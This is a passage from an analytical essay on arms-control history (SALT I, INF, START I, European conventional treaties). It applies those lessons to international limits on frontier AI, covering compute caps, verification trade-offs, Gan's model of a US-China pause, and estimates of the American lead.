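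American defence officials shared that forecast. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that the United States would eventually build a far better system than the Soviets because it was ahead in electronics, computing and precision manufacturing. This gave them good reason to keep competing, but Congress might not fund the effort.

Laird wanted a system called Safeguard, with a dozen main sites. Its first phase got through the Senate in August 1969 only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a 50–50 tie. By the autumn, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Laird and Packard no longer expected money for the full system any time soon. They then began to support a strict treaty that would limit the Soviets to two sites, the number Congress had approved for the United States. In April 1970 the Americans proposed such limits, and the Soviets accepted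 the principle at once.

After a Senate debate that summer, it seemed that Congress might fund more sites after all, as long as they protected missile fields in the Midwest. The Pentagon changed its position again and asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. After the Soviets refused, the American delegation came down to two to one. Laird and Packard then proposed that the United States deploy thousands of short-range interceptors beside its missile silos while the Soviets stayed limited to their single site around Moscow. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equality. The treaty allowed each country two sites, and the two countries later reduced the limit to one.

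Laird and Packard wanted an equal limit when they expected Congress to hold them back, and lost interest in it when they expected to be able to build. Little else had changed, so this is close to an ideal test of motive, and they were evidently seeking an advantage. But Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, wanted to restrict ABM systems throughout, because they thought such systems would upset the nuclear balance. The treaty needed the support of both groups.

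### The launcher freeze

The American position in offensive missiles was worse. The United States had stopped adding ICBM launchers in 1967, while the Soviet Union, judging from Nixon's figures, was adding nearly 200 a year. It was also building missile submarines quickly. After Vietnam, Congress was unwilling to pay for a matching programme, and the United States could not have put new launchers into service within five years anyway. It would therefore give up very little construction of its own in a freeze that stopped the Soviet buildup.

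The Soviets wanted a treaty on ABM systems alone because the American programme worried them. The Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles too. In May 1971 the two sides agreed to limit both at once, which gave the Soviets a limit on American defences and the Americans a halt to the Soviet build-up of launchers. Cameron thinks Nixon pushed for this agreement because his efforts on Vietnam and China had so far produced little, and he needed a success to show the public.

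| Limits agreed in May 1972 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---:|---:|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine missile launchers, if older launchers were scrapped | 710 | 950 |
| ABM sites | 2 | 2 |

The agreement left out bombers, in which the United States was ahead. It also left out multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which allow one missile to carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The United States put MIRVs on its land-based missiles in 1970 and its submarine missiles in 1971. The Soviet Union first put them on ICBMs in 1974 and on submarine missiles in 1979.

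Each side had offered to ban MIRVs on terms that suited itself. The Americans, who had already tested theirs, proposed to ban testing and deployment, with inspectors on Soviet soil, which would have locked in their lead in know-how. The Soviets, who had not tested any, proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing. That would have let them catch up before either side deployed anything. Neither government accepted the other's terms, and the Nixon administration expected to have around 3,200 of these warheads when the Interim Agreement expired in 1977.

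MIRVs changed the effect of freezing launchers. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for each missile it destroys, so it gains little by striking first. If each missile carries three accurate warheads and the attacker aims two at each silo, 100 missiles can threaten 150 silos. The Interim Agreement capped the number of silos but not the warheads that could attack them. Schelling complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks" since the early 1970s because it counted weapons and ignored changes in their accuracy, speed and number of warheads.

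### Who gained from SALT I?

In private, American officials talked about SALT I much as the lock-in argument predicts. In a memo of May 1969, Kissinger wrote that an agreement could freeze the balance in a way that "preserves 'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Laird told Nixon that under SALT I the United States could "still keep ahead" by making its missiles more accurate, at small cost. The agreement's scope is also consistent with the argument, since it restricted the launchers that the Soviets were building quickly but not the warheads and bombers in which the Americans led.

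The duration of the limits fits the theory less well, since a declining leader should want them to last. The freeze on launchers ran for only five years. In the ABM talks, American officials insisted on a clause allowing either side to withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake, which the Soviet delegates called unnecessary. The Pentagon hoped to return to missile defence when the technology was better and Congress more willing, a delay that might be expected of a follower. Ronald Reagan revived the idea of a national missile defence in 1983, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

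A concern for stability explains why Rogers and Smith wanted the ABM Treaty, and why it was meant to last indefinitely. It doesn't explain why the two governments left MIRVs unrestricted, since these rewarded a first strike more than most weapons did. Cameron suggests that American leaders had other aims. They wanted to contain the public backlash against the cost of the Cold War, which treaties helped them do, and to keep allies confident that the United States would still defend them, which required reassurance that new weapons helped to provide.

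Many American critics thought the Soviets had won. Senator Henry Jackson, who had been Nixon's ally on defence, complained that the president had given away too much, and Nixon privately had similar doubts. The freeze left the Soviets with 564 more ICBM launchers than the United States. Their missiles were also larger and had more *throw weight*, the load a missile can deliver. The former official Paul Nitze warned in 1976 that once the Soviets had mastered MIRVs, they could use this extra capacity to threaten America's land-based missiles and gain a one-sided advantage.

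The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) makes the broader charge that Washington cares more about keeping the arms control process going than about how agreements affect relative power. This describes Laird and Packard poorly, since they spent two years trying to get more ABM sites than the Soviets. It may be truer of the politicians who later defended the agreements.

Nitze was right about the size of the missiles but seems to have overestimated what the Soviets could do with them. Early Soviet MIRVs were not accurate enough to destroy silos reliably. By American estimates, the Soviet Union had 75 percent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs in 1980, most of them in fixed silos, while the United States had half its warheads on submarines, which were much harder to find. American analysts thought as many as 650 Soviet ICBMs could survive a first strike in 1979, but the real number was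 about 300. By then Soviet policymakers feared they were falling behind again.

The Americans feared losing ground because of how fast the Soviets were building launchers, and the Soviets feared losing ground to American technology. These fears made a deal easier to reach in 1972 but made the next one harder to defend at home. The Senate never approved the 1979 SALT II treaty, partly because critics said it did too little about the size of Soviet missiles.

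Whether SALT I slowed the Soviets is less clear. Another five years of building at the pace of the late 1960s would have given them almost 1,000 more ICBMs, but they might have stopped well short of that to spend the money on MIRVs. The agreement probably saved the Americans from a race in launchers that they were unwilling to pay for. They still faced a race in warheads, which they had chosen to leave open because they expected to win it.

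### Unequal cuts by the side in trouble

The Soviet economy was struggling when Mikhail Gorbachev became leader in 1985, and he wanted to reform it. He signed two treaties that required the Soviet Union to give up more than the United States did.

The first was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit Western Europe. NATO responded in 1979 by offering talks and announcing that, if they failed, it would deploy new American missiles in Europe. It began deploying them in 1983. Under the treaty, the Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846.

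The deal was less lopsided than it looks from those numbers. The American missiles in Europe threatened the Soviet Union itself, and Soviet leaders feared a sudden strike on Moscow. The SS-20s could not reach Washington. The Soviet Union therefore removed a danger to its capital by giving up weapons that mainly threatened America's allies. Even so, it gave up a large advantage in this type of missile.

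The concessions in the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, were more one-sided. Cameron compares where each government stood when talks resumed in 1985 with what they signed:

| Issue | American position in 1985 | Soviet position in 1985 | Result in 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New limits on missile defence and space weapons | None needed | A condition of any treaty | None |
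| Heavy ICBMs | Cut more than other weapons | No special cuts | Cut by half |
| Air-launched cruise missiles | Allow | Ban those with a range over 600 km | Allowed, under generous counting rules |
| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No limits | Ban those with a range over 600 km | A pledge, outside the treaty, to deploy no more than 880 nuclear ones |
| Mobile ICBMs | Ban | Allow | Allowed, with limits on their number and movement |

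The heavy ICBM was the Soviet SS-18, which carried ten warheads and had no American equivalent. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev agreed to cut the SS-18s from 308 to 154. American negotiators called these missiles uniquely dangerous to stability because they could destroy silos and were vulnerable enough that a government might launch them early for fear of losing them. Cameron accepts that this was a reasonable case against the SS-18 taken by itself. But the new American submarine missiles and cruise missiles could also destroy silos, and the United States resisted strict limits on those. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure."

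The counting rules also favored the United States. START I set a nominal limit of 6,000 warheads for each side. It counted up to 150 American bombers as carrying ten long-range nuclear cruise missiles each, although the B-52 could hold twenty. A bomber without these missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it carried. A Soviet analysis estimated that under these rules the United States could deploy more than 8,300 warheads and the Soviet Union about 7,400. American officials privately thought the difference could be even larger.

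Soviet negotiators had cared most about missile defence. In 1985 they demanded a ban on space weapons. The next year they asked for a promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for 15 to 20 years, then for ten. In September 1989 they agreed to a treaty on offensive weapons with no new restriction on defences. Gorbachev complained that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds" compared with his own.

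Gorbachev knew what he was giving away. He did it partly because he thought small advantages meant little when either country could destroy the other. He told the Politburo in 1987 that if they started counting rifle against rifle, they could forget about building socialism. He also wanted to cut military spending, and by the summer of 1991 he was hoping for financial help from the Western powers. At first he expected the Americans to match his concessions, but he overestimated the pressure they faced from their own voters.

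Some Soviet officials had their own reasons to agree. Experts in the foreign ministry thought that missiles in fixed silos were becoming too vulnerable and already wanted to move towards submarines and mobile launchers, so the cut in SS-18s was less of a sacrifice for them than it looked from Washington. The air force liked the bomber rules because it hoped for more aircraft, but it turned against the treaty in late 1991 when the money for them disappeared.

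Joshua Shifrinson's *Rising Titans, Falling Giants* (2018) argues that a stronger state will press a declining one in this way when the declining state is of no use against other rivals and can no longer defend its position. The Soviet Union increasingly met both conditions. Cameron's account of START I is consistent with this argument. He finds that the United States got its way mainly by holding out longer, and that Soviet concessions grew as the Soviet economy failed. A University of Chicago thesis, *Competitive Arms Control* (2021), also uses the INF Treaty and START I to test the argument that states seek a relative advantage through arms control.

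The Soviet Union is the more relevant case because it was the declining side. It was ahead in heavy ICBMs and intermediate-range missiles, but its overall position was getting worse, and it tried to preserve what it could. It wanted limits on cruise missiles and missile defences because American technology was the source of its trouble. But it waited until its need for an agreement was obvious, when the Americans had little reason to settle early and it no longer had the means to lock in its advantages.

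### Conventional forces in Europe

Agreements on conventional weapons provide a larger sample. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) presents a study by Lippert and Jordan Becker of 29 European agreements between 1919 and 2015. The sample includes the INF Treaty, which banned missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones. In 22 cases, the agreement kept the existing balance of forces or the existing battle lines. In the other seven, the stronger side accepted a relative loss. The stronger side did not become the weaker one in any of the 29 cases.

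Lippert and Becker expected stronger states to make concessions when they were short of money and either felt secure about the wider world or thought the balance with their rival was dangerously unstable. Money does seem to matter. By their coding, the stronger side was short of money in nine cases and made concessions in five of them, compared with two of the other twenty. In three of the seven cases with concessions, the stronger side accepted parity: Britain in the Washington naval treaty, the Soviet Union in the INF Treaty, and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact in the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

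The last of these shows how much the form of a limit matters. For years Moscow had asked for equal reductions, which favour the side with more. If one side has 200 tanks and the other 100, and each scraps 50, the ratio rises from 2:1 to 3:1. In 1990 Moscow accepted equal ceilings instead, and had to remove far more equipment than NATO did.

The count of 22 out of 29 is weaker evidence for lock-in than it looks, because many of these agreements were ceasefires or terms that the winners of a war imposed on the losers, so the weaker side had little choice. The sample also leaves out offers that failed, such as a freeze that a follower refused. And an agreement can keep the balance on the day it is signed without preserving it afterwards. The Global Governance Institute's *Stabilizing Europe's Security Architecture after the Russo-Ukraine War* judges that only about half of some 30 such agreements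 since the First World War were at least somewhat successful.

The study is more useful on the seven exceptions. Lippert and Becker had to judge from the historical record whether each government felt short of money, so hindsight may have influenced their judgments. Still, a leader that can't afford to keep its lead tends to accept a smaller one. Their result matches the naval evidence from 1921, when doubts about funding led all three main navies to negotiate.

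### Which pattern fits best

Bargains between the two superpowers best fit a pattern of agreement near parity. The Americans offered to stop the arms race when they had a nuclear monopoly and again when they had four times as many ICBMs as the Soviets, but neither offer led to an agreement. The two sides reached agreement in 1972, when the Soviets had more launchers, the Americans had better technology, and each side could give up something it doubted it could win. The 1963 test ban fits the pattern only partly, because the Soviets had closed much, but perhaps not all, of the gap in testing.

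The Soviet Union agreed to the deepest cuts later, when it was losing its competition with the United States. The treaties show that a state in decline may sign a bad deal, but they give a declining leader little reason to expect that arms control will protect its advantage, because the Soviet Union preserved so little by signing.

Parity may not fully explain the 1972 agreements. By then both countries could count missile silos by satellite, so they no longer had to agree on inspectors, which had been a major obstacle in 1946 and 1964. The Vietnam War had also made Nixon more eager for a deal than Johnson was in 1964. With only two countries and a handful of treaties to compare, nobody can separate these causes cleanly.

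The Soviet refusals are easier to interpret, because a follower that believes it can catch up within a few years has little reason to accept a freeze. The Soviets believed this, and they were right. A follower will consider limits on a weapon once the leader has lost most of its lead in it. The American advantages that survived SALT I were in weapons it did not cover, and the United States had to keep spending to maintain them.

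## Why a fixed balance of power is hard to keep

The leader can lose its advantage even while an agreement is in force. The follower may break the limit in secret. It may put its effort into whatever the limit leaves out, as Japan did with cruisers after 1922 and the Soviet Union did with multiple warheads after 1972. Or it may keep learning from the leader's past work while the leader makes no progress. A limit on AI would face all three problems.

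### What the limit leaves out

A common proposal is to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models trained under such a cap, so it would not pause AI. Suppose that each year new algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result. After three years, a training run at the cap would achieve what once took eight times as much computing power. Competition would shift from chips to research, which is bad for a leader whose main advantage is in chips.

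Countries outside the agreement could also upset the balance. Finke imagines one that was far behind but has bought enough chips to train at the cap and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice, which would let them resume work in time to stay ahead. The same clause would give a leader four months' warning if the follower withdrew openly, but none if it cheated.

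### Why states refuse inspections

Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for why rivals so rarely limit their arms. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side look. Their model explains why states often won't. It has a monitoring state and a rival that might arm, and each round goes as follows:

1. The monitoring state either acts against its rival, through war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers a division of whatever they are disputing.
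2. The rival decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If the rival accepts, it decides whether to try to arm. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*.
4. Everyone sees a successful attempt. The monitoring state detects a failed one with probability *τ*, which is higher if the rival is open.

An agreement saves the two sides the cost of arming or fighting. The monitoring state can use this saving, *S*, to reward the rival for complying, and can withdraw the reward if it discovers cheating. Let *G* be what the rival would gain from new weapons, and *β* the value it places on the next round relative to this one. If the rival stays closed, a deal is possible when

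*β*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *βλG* − *k*

The left side is the reward the rival can expect to lose by cheating, either because its weapons appear or because the leader detects the attempt. The right side is what the rival can expect to gain by cheating, minus the cost of trying.

Suppose the dispute is worth 100. War would leave the monitoring state with 65 and the rival with 30, destroying the other 5. With new weapons, the rival would get 60 from war instead of 30. Each attempt to build them costs 1 and succeeds one time in ten, and *β* is 0.9. The monitoring state must then be able to detect at least 31 percent of failed attempts. If the weapons would give the rival 70, the monitoring state must detect 53 percent. Close monitoring therefore matters most when cheating would work quickly or change the balance a great deal. A ban on all nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit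 of one hundred, because one hidden bomb would change the balance more under the ban.

If spies and satellites can't detect enough, the rival has to admit inspectors, who may learn where its forces are weak. In the example, the rival could always expel the inspectors and try to arm, an option worth about 32 to it, so any deal leaves at most 68 for the monitoring state. If the inspectors' discoveries raised the value of attacking from 65 to 70, the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the deal. The rival can foresee this, so it keeps the inspectors out.

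Coe and Vaynman call this the *transparency–security trade-off*. Monitoring must reveal enough to assure one side that the other is complying, but not so much that it exposes the other to attack. In some cases no level of monitoring does both. Without the trade-off, the two sides in their model always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. If inspections were certain to detect cheating and revealed nothing else, a cheater would gain nothing it couldn't get from an open arms race, and both sides would save money by avoiding that race.

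### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself rather than hiding weapons. Inspectors wanted to see his palaces because they were big enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On captured tapes, Saddam's officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime, and almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites where inspections posed that danger.

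American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That is a strong claim, since it assumes Washington wanted Saddam gone mainly because of the weapons. Their explanation of his behaviour doesn't depend on that assumption.

Between the world wars, the great powers never extended their naval limits to armies or air forces, which spies could not check as easily as battleships. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers, and conscription could expand an army quickly. Inspections could have dealt with this, as they had in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. But Britain resisted them because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It had promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that the French would learn from inspections how little Britain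 could do to keep that promise.

The CIA described the same problem in 1951, when it studied a possible agreement to inspect American and Soviet forces. It wanted both to minimise the risk to the United States and to force the Soviets to disclose as much as possible, but found these aims "largely contradictory". More thorough inspections would also reveal more American secrets. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman add that American officials had private doubts about the inspections they proposed for the missile freeze of 1964.

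The satellites that made inspectors unnecessary in 1972 could count launchers much more reliably than missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers. Rivals tend to limit what they can see and keep competing in what they can't, which is one way that hidden cheating and competition outside a treaty are connected.

Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the Americans wanted to inspect any Soviet missile site at any time, but they retreated when they realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. The INF Treaty instead allowed continuous monitoring at the gate of one factory on each side. The Soviet factory made both a banned missile and a permitted one with the same first stage, so the Americans designed a scanner that measured the second stage without revealing much else. One Soviet general had objected that inspectors would "see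 all that shame", and Soviet political leaders had decided that their generals were mainly trying to hide disorganisation.

This case supports the theory, but Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was largely by what officials believed, and those beliefs changed after Gorbachev took power. The Soviets may have accepted inspections because they were less dangerous than Soviet officials had thought, or the officials may have decided that inspections were less dangerous because they now wanted a treaty.

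### Technology with civilian uses

Limits are harder to monitor when a weapon resembles something civilians use. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) divide this problem into two parts. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It determines how much inspectors might learn that is unrelated to the agreement. The table gives examples from their study of 24 military technologies.

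| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to a deal: long-range missiles after 1970 | States rely on intelligence or restrict inspections: warships, combat aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | States need intrusive inspections but can accept them: nuclear material | The "dead zone", where deals almost always fail: cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970 |

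Nuclear inspections are tolerable because nuclear plants are largely separate from the rest of a country's economy and armed forces. An inspector who sees everything in a power station learns little about the country's tanks. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. Inspections might have shown what a spacecraft was for, but they would also have exposed technology that American forces and companies used widely.

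Vaynman and Volpe did not include AI among the 24 technologies they studied, but in their conclusion they place it in the dead zone. An inspector might need to see the inner workings of a military AI system to tell it from a civilian one. Governments would refuse, because their armed forces and industries will use similar systems widely. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, although other states could then respond only after the harm was done.

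Coe and Vaynman's argument is persuasive when applied to a ban on military AI. It is weaker against a limit on all frontier training, because inspectors wouldn't need to distinguish military models from civilian ones. They mention that the interwar powers could similarly have made armies easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. That would have harmed their economies, and a broad limit on AI has the same drawback.

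Inspectors could also verify a broad limit by checking hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a science brief, judges that nobody can yet reliably verify a model's inner workings to another party, but it considers computing power one of the most promising things to check. Chips and data centres are at least physical objects that inspectors can count. Inspections would still risk disclosing sensitive information, because the same data centres may serve businesses, government agencies and researchers. Agreements on AI might then be difficult but possible, as they are for warships.

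### How a follower catches a leader that has stopped

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier AI to find out how long it could last. In the model, capability runs from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If *L* is the leader's capability and *B* the follower's, the follower advances at the rate

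*dB*/*dt* = *a* × *e*^(*γt*) × *r*(*B*) + *δ*(*L* − *B*)

The first term is the follower's own research. It starts from a base speed *a*, grows at rate *γ* as the follower gets more compute, and speeds up by a factor *r*(*B*) as its models become more useful to its researchers. The second term is diffusion, which closes a fraction *δ* of the remaining gap each month.

Diffusion slows as the follower catches up, because there is less left to learn from the leader. Suppose the gap is 100 units, the follower's own research adds 3 units a month, and diffusion closes 10 percent of the remaining gap each month. The follower gains about 13 units a month at first, but only about 5 a month once the gap is down to 20. It would take almost 15 months to catch a leader that has stopped, compared with fewer than 8 at the initial speed.

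In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. A leader that pauses alone therefore stays ahead for longer than its six-month lead suggests, but not indefinitely.

Now suppose both countries pause. Neither advances, so the gap stays the same, but both keep adding chips to serve customers and do safety research. Compute doubles every six months, and Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. If the follower starts cheating later in the pause, it has the same gap to close but more chips. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

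The leader's *response window* is this time minus the time it needs to restart its own programme. In Powell's model of preventive war, the leader could see the follower's power growing. Here, the follower's ability to break out changes while its visible capability stays the same.

### When monitoring costs too much

Gan then asks whether both countries would sign and comply. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country advances secretly and its rival never responds, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival detects the cheating in time, it restarts its programme and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the rival gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by staying paused.

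With these payoffs, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 percent. The cheater would then average 2.5, the same as it gets by complying. A shorter window leaves fewer chances to detect anything, so monitoring must be more intensive. If *m* is the average number of times a month that monitoring would detect an ongoing violation, and *w* is the window in months, deterrence requires

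*m* ≥ 0.383/*w*

Each country pays 27*m* for monitoring but gains only 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5. An agreement can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than it gains by cooperating.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
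| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, the two countries could still deter each other, but they would rather race than bear that cost. Plan A, a proposed American-Chinese agreement, includes a five-year pause.

Gan's variations on the example give very different dates. All of them assume a planned pause of 36 months.

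| Change to the example | Last month in which the deal can hold |
|---|---:|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 41 percent of the follower's initial progress | 2.5 |
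| The follower has as much compute as the leader and no diffusion | Never starts |

If monitoring costs half as much, the deal lasts almost to the end of the pause. After month 31.8, a cheater no longer has time to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. Matched safety research also lowers the risk of catastrophe while both countries comply, which makes cooperating more valuable and cheating less tempting. The countries will then pay more for monitoring and need less of it. But this benefit disappears if verifying the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than about 27 percent.

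### How far to trust the dates

The dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements rather than measurements, and come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing American AI development. The 81 percent diffusion share is the value that makes the model fit those two figures. If the follower relies more on its own research than that share implies, it will catch up sooner. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, and says the values placed on survival and strategic control, which determine the payoffs, have no evidence behind them.

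Gan's model calculates how long the leader has to respond to a cheating follower, but assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a cheating leader. If that time also shrinks as the leader's compute grows, the deal may hold only until month 12.4. A follower worried about this has reason to want the leader's chips limited too.

Catching up also may not be decisive. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the top capability level first if it restarts on schedule after 36 months. This is because the follower, once ahead, has nobody to learn from, and its own research is much slower than the leader's. The follower's breakout matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to attack.

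Deterrence is weak protection here as well. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway succeeds about 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than three times what either country is willing to pay even at the start. A leader that doubts that its rival weighs risks as assumed in the model would want a much larger margin.

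The most important omission, which Coe and Vaynman's work brings out, is the security risk of letting a rival see inside data centres and laboratories. Gan counts only the resources used for monitoring. Including the security risk would make each country less willing to fund inspections. The effect could grow during the pause, because a shrinking window requires more inspections and each may expose more secrets. The leader also worries that inspectors might carry home the knowledge that keeps it ahead, which would speed up diffusion and further shorten the time the follower needs to catch up.

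Gan also leaves out false alarms and renegotiation, and treats the growth of compute as fixed. False alarms would make cooperation harder, but repeated renewals might make it easier, since each country would have more future benefits to lose by cheating.

### What this means for lock-in

If compute keeps growing and everything else stays the same, the leader's response window shrinks in every version of Gan's example that starts with one. A pause can therefore preserve the leader's advantage while shortening the time that advantage protects it. After two years of full compliance in the main example, the leader is exactly as far ahead as before but has less than half as long to react.

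Under these conditions, the long pause that a declining leader would want is the hardest kind to sustain. The leader could ask for a shorter pause, or for monitoring that becomes stricter each year. It could also try to limit the growth of compute as well as the training of new models. This would address the cause directly, but it would be expensive because both countries also want the chips that make a breakout faster for their businesses.

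## Whether the American lead in AI is shrinking, and what its holders believe

The argument about decline applies to the United States only if American leaders expect to lose ground to China in AI. Whether they should depends on the measure. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, but American companies have many times as much *compute* (the chips, data centres and power used to train and run models).

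### How many months behind

Researchers usually measure the gap by how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is today. The research group Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. On that index, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. In the spring of 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, ran nine benchmarks, two of them with unpublished questions, and found that a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was about eight months behind.

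On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. It beat the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic in a test of website coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that the commanding American lead was gone. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the blogger scaling01, put Kimi K3 about 1.5 months behind the US frontier on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but about 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. If the trends held, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index and never on Epoch's.

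The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to short coding problems and to tasks that models carry out as agents, taking many steps with little supervision. Chinese labs do well at these. Epoch's index estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, choosing the values that best fit all the results at once. If a model has capability *C* and a benchmark has difficulty *D*, the expected score is

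1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Doing well on easy tests counts for little if the model fails the hard ones, and on a hard mathematics benchmark Kimi K3 did worse than an OpenAI model that was seven months old.

The same formula shows why percentage gaps can mislead. Suppose *s* is 1 and the leader is one unit ahead. On a test where the follower scores 50 percent, the leader scores 73. After both improve by two units, the follower scores 88 and the leader 95. The gap has fallen from 23 points to 7, although the leader is still one unit ahead.

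Many of the reports that China is catching up use percentages. Caixin Global (2026) gave a gap of 2.7 percent in April, from Stanford's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) took its June figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, which had found an average gap of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". These figures can't all belong to one series, since April's 2.7 percent is lower than October's record. Compression of scores near the top of the scale doesn't explain all of the narrowing. When scaling01 corrected for it, the two fastest Chinese labs had still improved more quickly at their peak than the American ones.

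The gap was wider in hacking, which governments care a good deal about. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 flaws in the software that runs Chrome. The strongest American models managed to run their own code on the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the best American models completed 28.5.

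By November, estimates of the American lead had returned to about where they were before Kimi K3. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put American labs six to nine months ahead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the lead at up to nine months and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on copying. The gap seems to have narrowed in the summer of 2026 and then widened again, and there isn't good evidence that the American lead is steadily shrinking.

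The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that leading models can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a follower six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long as the leader's. If the doubling time were eight months, the same follower could handle tasks about three-fifths as long.

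### Chips, power and customers

The American lead in compute is much larger, although its size depends on what one compares.

| Comparison | United States to China |
|---|---:|
| Data-centre power, end of 2026 | about 2.3 to 1 |
| Total AI compute | 7 or 9 to 1 |
| Colossus 2 and Huawei's Horinger site | about 14 to 1 |
| Compute in the chips Nvidia and Huawei make in 2026 | about 25 to 1 |

Electricity is China's strength, but the United States still has more data-centre capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China. Chinese data centres also get less computing out of each gigawatt because their chips are worse. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much total AI compute as China, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the figure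 at nine.

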